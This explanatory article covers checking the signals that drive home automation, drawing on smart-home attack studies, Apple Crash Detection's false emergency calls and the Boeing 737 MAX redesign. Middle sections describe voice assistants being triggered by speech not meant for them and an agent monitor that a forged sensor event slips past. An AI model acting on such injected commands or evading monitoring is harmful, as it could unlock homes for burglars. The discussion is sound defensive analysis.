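The researchers also modelled an attacker who can read every sensor live and has trained a copy of Peeves. With the detection rate set to 99%, a randomly timed forgery would succeed 1% of the time. The attacker could raise this to 56% for "fridge closed" by waiting for a promising moment, which typically took about eight minutes. For "door opened", the success rate rose only to 2%, because most traces of a door opening appear after it opens and the attacker usually recognises a good moment too late.

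The experiment also revealed false reports that no attacker had caused. A window shade acknowledged commands while it was stuck, and a radiator valve failed to detect that a blocked pin had left it heating constantly. Detecting faults like these may be a better reason to install such a system at home than guarding against a burglar who can compromise a door sensor.

### When the checking sensors lie too

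Peeves makes the strong assumption that an attacker can't alter the hub's software or the readings of the checking sensors. In the experiment, the door's magnetic switch was connected to the same small computer as the magnetometer and several other sensors. An intruder on that computer could have forged both the switch's report and some of the best evidence for it. Similarly, a malicious app on the old SmartThings platform could have followed its false carbon monoxide event with a false confirmation from a second detector.

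Peeves also doesn't address "masking", in which an attacker suppresses the report of a real event. It runs a check only when a report arrives, so if a burglar opens the door and the sensor sends no report, it has nothing to verify. A system that detects masking has to monitor the other sensors continuously and detect when a door seems to have opened without a report.

Later work examines these stronger attackers. *Haunted house*, a follow-up to the Peeves study, uses the same office set-up and covers masking and attackers who can change live sensor data. *Evasion Attacks and Defenses on Smart Home Physical Event Verification* studies attacks on the verification systems themselves. As in the back-door example, the danger it describes is that a false or missing report can trigger a household's own automations and so give an attacker indirect control over devices such as locks.

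### Speech that wasn't meant for the assistant

Language-model assistants that listen to a room need a different kind of check. If someone on television says "turn off the lights", a second microphone will confirm that somebody said it, but that doesn't establish whether the assistant should obey.

*From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that process sound, distinguishes hearing a sound from establishing who or what made it, whether it was meant for the agent, and whether the speaker has the authority to give instructions. If an agent with long-term memory gets this wrong, it may also store the mistake and rely on it later.

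The way an assistant processes sound affects which of these questions it can answer. Many systems transcribe speech and give the language model only the text, so the model can't detect that a voice came from a loudspeaker. Wang and colleagues describe an alternative, SELMA, a speech model that also judges, while processing the audio, whether someone is talking to the device. This could help with television speech and overheard conversations, but not with a guest who directly asks the assistant to open the safe.

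PromptShield Home, Zhang and colleagues' test with the real fall and the yoga pose, also included scenes with television speech, text on a screen, and people talking to each other. A model that saw only the video acted wrongly in at most 1 of the 14 scenes that called for no action. When it also received a transcript of the speech, it acted wrongly in 4. Another model, which processed video and sound together, changed its decision in 16 of the 17 scored scenes when the researchers repeated the test with different random settings.

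These numbers are small and the scenes were staged, but the results suggest that a second kind of input doesn't necessarily help a model check the first. The transcript added speech recognition errors and more words that the model could mistake for a command, and it didn't help the model test what it saw.

The study's most favourable number, 94.1% (16 of 17 scenes), is the share that would be correct if something always chose the right answer from either the conventional detectors or the video model. Nobody has built anything that can make this choice. The score is also little evidence of how well the two complement each other, because the study's detectors always act and its model almost never does, and a rule that always acts combined with a rule that never acts would score 100% by the same method.

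### Monitoring what the assistant does

A home can monitor the assistant's actions instead of its inputs. *AegisMCP* (Zhan, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for agents that control a home through MCP. The detector records which tools the agent calls, in what order, and which internet addresses receive data. It then looks for unusual patterns, such as an agent disabling a siren and then unlocking a door. In tests on an emulated smart home and a small set of physical equipment, it raised alerts in under a second on an inexpensive processor.

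The monitor could catch an agent that follows a stranger's instructions to send private files to a new address, even if each call looks harmless by itself. It is less useful against a false sensor report because it assumes that the devices' own software is trustworthy and doesn't check whether reported events happened. After a forged "arrived home" message, the agent may make the same calls it makes every evening, so the monitor has nothing unusual to detect.

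### Agreement within a threshold

When two sources report numbers, ordinary code can compare them with a simple rule. It accepts the reports if

|x₁ − x₂| ≤ t

where x₁ and x₂ are the two values and t is the largest difference the owner will tolerate. For example, a home server might compare the position of the owner's phone with that of their car before it treats the owner as nearly home.

The threshold has to allow for ordinary measurement errors. Suppose the phone's position is typically off by 20 metres and the car's by 15, and the errors are independent. The typical difference between them is √(20² + 15²) = 25 metres, so a threshold of 25 metres would reject many genuine pairs of readings. A threshold of 50 metres would reject far fewer, but it would also let an attacker who controls one source shift its reported position by tens of metres without detection, which may be enough to cross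 the boundary of the home.

The two reports also have to describe the same moment. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 140 metres in ten seconds, so even a short delay can make two accurate reports conflict.

Agreement between two sources is much weaker evidence if they can fail together. Suppose each source is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong at once in only 1 of every 10,000 reports. But if half of each source's errors come from a shared cause, both are wrong in about 1 of every 200. Testing each source separately wouldn't reveal the difference, because each is still wrong 1% of the time.

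The same problem affects agents that manage computer networks. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* includes compromised operational evidence among the threats to such agents. It argues that agents with more autonomy need stronger evidence and independently enforced safeguards, but finds that the evidence of safety is much less complete for agents that change systems than for those that only read data. In one example, a service slows down after an update, and the agent consults logs, performance measurements and records of individual requests. If all three come from one compromised server, they are not independent and can point to the same wrong cause. A stranger's text may also appear in several logs at once.

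### Three reports from one phone

Suppose a home server unlocks the door only if a phone reports that it is inside the home's location boundary, connected to the home Wi-Fi, and within range of a small Bluetooth transmitter in the hall. These reports rely on three kinds of radio signal, but the phone sends them all, so an attacker who controls its software can forge all three from another country.

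The reports aren't useless. If somebody fools only the satellite receiver, an honest phone will still report that it can't find the home Wi-Fi or the transmitter. Whether the three sources count as separate therefore depends on what has gone wrong. The table compares them with two sources that don't pass through the phone:

| Evidence | False satellite signals, phone elsewhere | Compromised phone elsewhere | Stolen phone at the house |
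|---|---|---|---|
| Phone reports its location | Wrongly supports "arrived home" | Can support it | Supports it |
| Phone reports the home Wi-Fi | Contradicts it | Can support it | Supports it |
| Phone reports the Bluetooth transmitter | Contradicts it | Can support it | Supports it |
| Router lists the phone as connected | Contradicts it | Contradicts it | Supports it |
| Owner enters a code at the door | Missing | Missing | Missing, unless the thief knows the code |

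The router's list helps with a compromised phone because the router makes its own observation. The server has to get the list directly from the router, because a compromised phone could forge a screenshot or status message. If the phone is stolen, the server needs evidence about the person, such as a code entered at the door.

Ordinary code should do the checking, as with a schema, because a language model that read all the reports would be a shared point of failure even if the sensors were separate.

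An owner can look for such shared points by tracing each report back through the devices, accounts and programs that handle it. For example, if the server reads the positions of a phone and a car from the same online account, anyone with the password may be able to change both. The home server is also a shared point, but an attacker who controls it can open the lock without forging any reports.

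## Crash detection and the Boeing 737 MAX: limits on what a sensor reading may do

A second source stops many false signals, but some will still get through, so the owner has to decide how much the server may do when one arrives. Engineers have faced the same decision in systems with no attacker and no language model. Apple's crash detection calls the emergency services when a phone's sensors register what looks like a car crash. The Boeing 737 MAX airliner had software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Both systems acted when they shouldn't have, and their manufacturers then changed them.

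### A phone that calls for help by itself

Apple introduced Crash Detection in September 2022 with the iPhone 14 and that year's watches. Apple (2022) lists five sensors: an accelerometer that measures forces up to 256 times gravity, a gyroscope, a barometer for changes in cabin pressure, GPS for changes in speed, and a microphone for loud noises. No single reading triggers a call, and no set number of signs must be present, according to an interview covered in MacRumors' *Apple Executives Offer Closer Look at iPhone 14's Crash Detection* (2022).

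Comparing readings from different sensors catches some errors, but a hard fall on a ski slope can produce crash-like readings from several sensors at once. Every reading may then be accurate even though the conclusion that a car has crashed is wrong.

Apple's support page, as of August 2026, describes what happens next:

1. The device sounds an alarm and shows an alert for 10 seconds. The owner can call for help or dismiss it.
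2. If the owner does neither, a 30-second countdown begins, with loud whoops, strong vibration and flashing lights.
3. At the end of the countdown, the device calls the emergency services and plays a recorded message with its estimated coordinates.
4. It also sends its location to any emergency contacts the owner has added.

The recording told dispatchers that the owner "was in a severe car crash and is not responding to their phone", The Colorado Sun reported in December 2022. The message presents both statements as facts, although the device detected only the lack of response and inferred the crash.

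### False calls, rescues and repairs

Between 18 September and 9 October 2022, an emergency centre in Ohio received 12 calls from iPhones whose owners were riding a roller coaster, according to *WCPO* (2022), the University of Cincinnati's summary of a local news report. In Summit County, Colorado, dispatchers handled 71 automated calls from skiers in one December weekend, none of them for an emergency. The monthly count there rose from 111 in November to 338 in December and 524 in January, according to The Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*.

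Each call took time. If the skier didn't answer a return call, a sheriff's deputy took over and might ask the ski patrol to search the location. In a Minnesota county with one dispatcher on duty at a time, an official estimated that false calls had taken nearly 30 hours of work (Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*).

Crash Detection has also reported real crashes. In the same month as Summit County's 71 false calls, two iPhones alerted dispatchers in nearby Vail at the same moment after their owners had been in a car crash. The New York Times' *‘My Watch Thinks I’m Dead’* (2023) describes a case collected by Apple in which a watch called for help after a driver in Indianapolis hit a telephone pole. But dispatchers in Colorado had trouble recalling a skier whom a watch had saved. Without a count of rescues, nobody can say how many false calls there are for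 each real one.

Apple changed Crash Detection in three software updates between November 2022 and March 2023, but MacRumors' *iOS 16.4 Further Optimizes iPhone 14's Crash Detection After False 911 Calls* (2023) notes that the company gave no details. It is hard to tell whether the changes worked. Summit County's January total was the highest of the three months even though it came after the first update, but more people may have been skiing by then, and more of them may have owned a new phone.

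Apple made two other changes that are easier to understand. In April 2023, it began telling people who called by accident to stay on the line and explain that they didn't need help, which saves the dispatcher from calling back (MacRumors' *Apple Directs Users Not to Hang Up on Operators* (2023)). Apple also lengthened the countdown before a call from about 20 seconds to about 40. The earlier figure is based on a second stage of 10 seconds, which MacRumors (2023) reported in February 2023. The extra time helps only people who notice the alarm, and skiers in helmets and thick clothing often don't.

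### One faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than its predecessor's and sit higher and farther forward. In some unusual manoeuvres with the nose high, this makes the pilot's control column feel lighter than the rules allow. Boeing added software called MCAS to correct the feel. It tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose tends to drop and the pilot has to pull harder.

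MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors for it, but MCAS used only one at a time. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that a single sensor was acceptable because the safety analysis had classed MCAS as non-hazardous.

A Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019 crashed soon after take-off, killing 346 people in total. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) describes the fault common to both in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*. One sensor wrongly reported a high angle, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots could counter this with a switch on the control wheel, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again. Each command moved the stabiliser by a further fixed amount, whatever its position.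 After several commands, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the column alone.

A repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft. The computer that relays the readings marks a value as "valid" if the sensor's electrical circuit works, so it can't detect a miscalibrated sensor or a bent vane. The FAA calls such readings "valid erroneous" data. An "arrived home" message with a correct signature but the wrong location is the same kind of error.

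The FAA first relied on pilots to handle the fault. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault, switched off the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew could do the same, and in November 2018 it ordered airlines to use a revised emergency procedure. The second crash came four months later. For the redesign, the FAA required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out such a procedure.

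### The redesign's three limits

Boeing's new software restricts MCAS in three ways:

1. **The two sensors must agree.** If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight and alerts the crew.
2. **MCAS may act once per event.** It can move the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees, and less at high speed. It can't act again until the measured angle has fallen well below the level that triggers it. Using the switch pauses MCAS but no longer resets it.
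3. **MCAS may not give a command that the pilots can't counteract.** The software compares the stabiliser's position with its position when MCAS first acted. If the difference reaches a limit, MCAS turns off for the rest of the flight. Boeing set this limit so that pilots can still keep the aircraft level with the control column alone.

The 5.5-degree limit allows for the sensors' tolerances and for differences in airflow on the two sides of the aircraft. Two sensors that are wrong in the same way would still pass, but the other two limits cover that case because they work even if the reading is completely wrong.

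They also make a fallback possible. If the computer detects a broken circuit in one sensor, MCAS keeps working with the other one alone. The FAA accepts this reliance on a single sensor, which was the original mistake, because a second failure on the same flight is extremely improbable and could cause only one limited command.

Turning MCAS off when the sensors disagree is reasonable, because the aircraft rarely needs it in normal flight. A home server can likewise leave the door locked if a reported arrival is doubtful. Crash Detection has no such safe default, because the owner may be unconscious and could die if it does nothing.

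### When a signal is good enough to act on

The difference between these cases comes down to what an error costs. Let p be the probability that a signal is true, B the benefit of acting if it is true, and C the cost of acting if it is false, both compared with doing nothing. Acting is worthwhile on average if

pB > (1 − p)C

which is the same as

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose 1 in 500 "arrived home" signals is false, so p is 0.998. For a hall light, the harm of switching it on wrongly is about equal to the benefit of switching it on correctly, so B = C = 1. The threshold is then 0.5, and p is well above it.

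Unlocking the front door still has only a small benefit, saving the owner the trouble of finding a key. But an unlocked door in an empty house could lead to a burglary. With B = 1 and C = 1,000, the threshold is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999, so the signal, at 0.998, falls just short. Unlocking would give an average result of 0.998 × 1 − 0.002 × 1,000, a loss of about 1.

A cross-check can raise p enough to unlock the door. Suppose the server has independent evidence that is ten times more likely if the owner is home than if they aren't. The odds that the signal is true then rise from 499 to 1 to 4,990 to 1, which makes p about 0.9998.

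The result depends heavily on C, the harm of a false unlocking, which the owner has to guess. If they set C at 10,000, the threshold rises to about 0.9999 and the same evidence no longer justifies unlocking. Boeing's original analysis had a similar weakness. A single sensor may be acceptable for a function that can't do much harm, but repeated MCAS commands could crash an aircraft.

The owner also can't measure p very precisely. At two arrivals a day, collecting 500 signals takes about eight months. If one of them is false, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The door's threshold of 1 in 1,000 is well within that range, so a household will rarely have enough data to justify unlocking a door by this calculation.

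### Why most crash calls can be false

A true call from Crash Detection has a large benefit. If reaching an unconscious person does 1,000 times as much good as a false call does harm, a call is justified when the chance of a real emergency is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. All 71 calls in Summit County were false, but the underlying share of real emergencies could still be as high as about 4%, so these calls don't show that it was below the threshold. Crash Detection may therefore be worth having even if nearly all its calls are false.

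But the harm from a false call varies. Summit County's centre answers calls in the order they arrive, so a false call from a skier's watch can delay the answer to a call about a heart attack, and this becomes more likely as false calls increase. The burden also falls on dispatchers and other callers, while the device's owner gets the benefit. The head of the Summit County centre suggested that Apple should run its own call centre if it wanted the feature.

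False calls can also reduce the benefit of true ones. The Summit County director warned that her dispatchers might become desensitised. In neighbouring Grand County, the sheriff decided dispatchers should ignore automated calls from the slopes if nobody spoke. He argued that none had been a real emergency and that a passer-by usually sees a fallen skier. This may be a sensible use of limited staff, but it means the call would not help an unconscious skier whom nobody had seen.

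The same reading also means different things in different places. A violent stop on a motorway is probably a crash, while one on a ski slope is probably a fall. A single p for all of Apple's customers would hide this difference. Similarly, an "arrived home" signal is more believable at the owner's usual time than when their calendar shows them abroad, provided strangers can't write to that calendar.

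### An attacker chooses the moment

The 1 in 500 figure describes ordinary errors, such as a late message or a poor location fix. A burglar who can forge the signal sends it only when it is false, so p is zero for those signals, however reliable the phone has been for the past year.

A forged signal also raises C. Harm is almost certain because the burglar is standing outside, whereas after an ordinary error the door may stand unlocked for a few minutes with nobody near it. An average over past errors therefore underestimates C as well as overestimating p.

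The owner also can't rely on the factor of ten from the cross-check. If the second source is the router's list of connected phones, a stolen phone brought to the house produces both the signal and the evidence for it, so p doesn't rise.

An owner could include a guess about how often burglars attack. But that rate depends partly on the rule itself, because a house that unlocks after two particular signals gives burglars a reason to learn to produce both.

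The calculation is still useful for faults and accidents. For attacks, it is better to ask what would happen if the signal were false every time, as with the redesigned MCAS's limit on its own commands. A false signal that turns on a hall light for a burglar is a minor problem, but one that opens a door is serious. This difference supports Home Assistant's advice against using webhooks for locks.

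### What confirmation costs

Asking the owner before acting can help, but it takes time and attention. What the system should do when the owner doesn't respond also depends on the action. Crash Detection acts unless the owner cancels, because an owner who doesn't respond may be injured. If the owner doesn't respond to a request to unlock a door, they may not be there, so the door should stay locked until they approve.

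*Effect of a grace period on false alarm rates* (Hup, Bouchnaf and colleagues, 2026), a study of watches that detect cardiac arrest and call an ambulance, measured how quickly people cancel an alarm. The analysis covered 25 people, whose watches gave 416 alarms at unpredictable times during an afternoon and evening. The researchers used a model to estimate that wearers would cancel 98.3% of vibrating alarms within 10 seconds and 99.6% within 20. With sound alone, the figures were 89.4% and 95.5%.

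Two existing detectors would each produce more than 500 false alarms per wearer a year. A 20-second wait would reduce this to about two, which the researchers still consider too many. At that rate, a million wearers would mean about two million false calls a year.

Waiting also does harm when the alarm is real. Each minute of delay before the first shock lowers the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest by about 6%, so a 10-second delay lowers it by about 1%. Hup and colleagues therefore recommend waiting only 10 to 20 seconds.

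Real wearers would probably respond more slowly than the participants, who knew that alarms were coming and competed for a bonus paid to the fastest. The analysed alarms also started only after the wearer had kept still for 10 seconds, which skiers rarely do.

A device can avoid some of these interruptions by checking for a second sign of an emergency before it calls. After a hard fall, Apple Watch's older Fall Detection feature starts its countdown to an automatic call only once the wearer has been still for about a minute, according to Apple's *Safety Features & Privacy*. This should prevent many false calls, but it also delays the call for someone who is unconscious.

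For a home assistant, the larger problem is probably the owner's fatigue. If 1 in 500 arrival signals is false and the server asks the owner to confirm every signal, the owner will on average answer "yes" 499 times for every "no", and will probably soon stop reading the requests. The server should therefore ask only about the few actions that justify the interruption.

Asking the owner to enter a code at the door, rather than answer a prompt on the phone, still protects the house if a thief has the phone. However, the code could then open the door without any signal from the phone. The signal can still add some protection if the keypad accepts the code only for a few minutes after an arrival, but the owner would then need an ordinary key when the phone's battery is flat.

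### Effect limits for the phone signal

The phone signal needs limits on time, repetition and reversal as well as on the actions themselves.

A message should expire, because the owner may have left again by the time it arrives. A confirmation should expire too, so that a "yes" given at six o'clock can't open the door at seven.

To limit repetition, the server can copy the rule of one activation per event and ignore a second "arrived home" until it receives "left home". If a bad connection loses the "left home" message, the light won't turn on at the next arrival, which is a tolerable failure. An attacker who can forge both messages could alternate them, so the server also needs an hourly cap on activations. In the original MCAS, releasing the switch restarted the automation, and a correction by hand must not do that here. If someone turns the light off, it should stay off until the next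 arrival.

When the redesigned MCAS finishes, it returns the stabiliser to its earlier position unless the pilot has since chosen another. A home server can likewise record each device's previous state and restore it unless a person has since changed the device. Reversing an action doesn't always reverse its effects, however. A light wastes only a little electricity before the server turns it off again, but relocking a door doesn't recover anything stolen while it was unlocked.

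Locking and unlocking therefore need different rules. A false "left home" signal might lock out someone who is in the garden, which is annoying and could be worse in cold weather, but a spare key usually solves the problem. A false signal that unlocks the door can expose the whole house. The "left home" signal may lock the door without further checks, as long as people inside can always open it by hand.

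The table applies these rules to a household with one front door. Its numbers are reasonable starting points that an owner should adjust. The earlier calculation allowed unlocking after a cross-check, but the table requires confirmation because a stolen phone can pass that check.

| What the signal may do | "Arrived home" | "Left home" | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | Switch on the hall light; heat the house to a temperature the owner has set | Lock the front door | The message is under two minutes old. The server acts once per arrival or departure and at most four times an hour. The light goes off after 20 minutes if nobody moves in the house. |
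| Act after a cross-check | Stop the lights that make an empty house look occupied | Turn the heating down; switch on the burglar alarm | The second report comes from a device other than the phone and is under two minutes old. If the reports conflict, the server changes nothing and notifies the owner. |
| Act after confirmation | Unlock the front door; switch off the burglar alarm | Shut off the water | The owner enters a code at the door or on a panel in the house. Each confirmation covers one action and expires after one minute. The door locks again 30 seconds after it closes. |
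| Never | Add a phone or a door code; switch off a smoke or carbon monoxide alarm; delete the log; change these limits | The same | The owner makes such changes by logging in to the server, and no signal can start them. |
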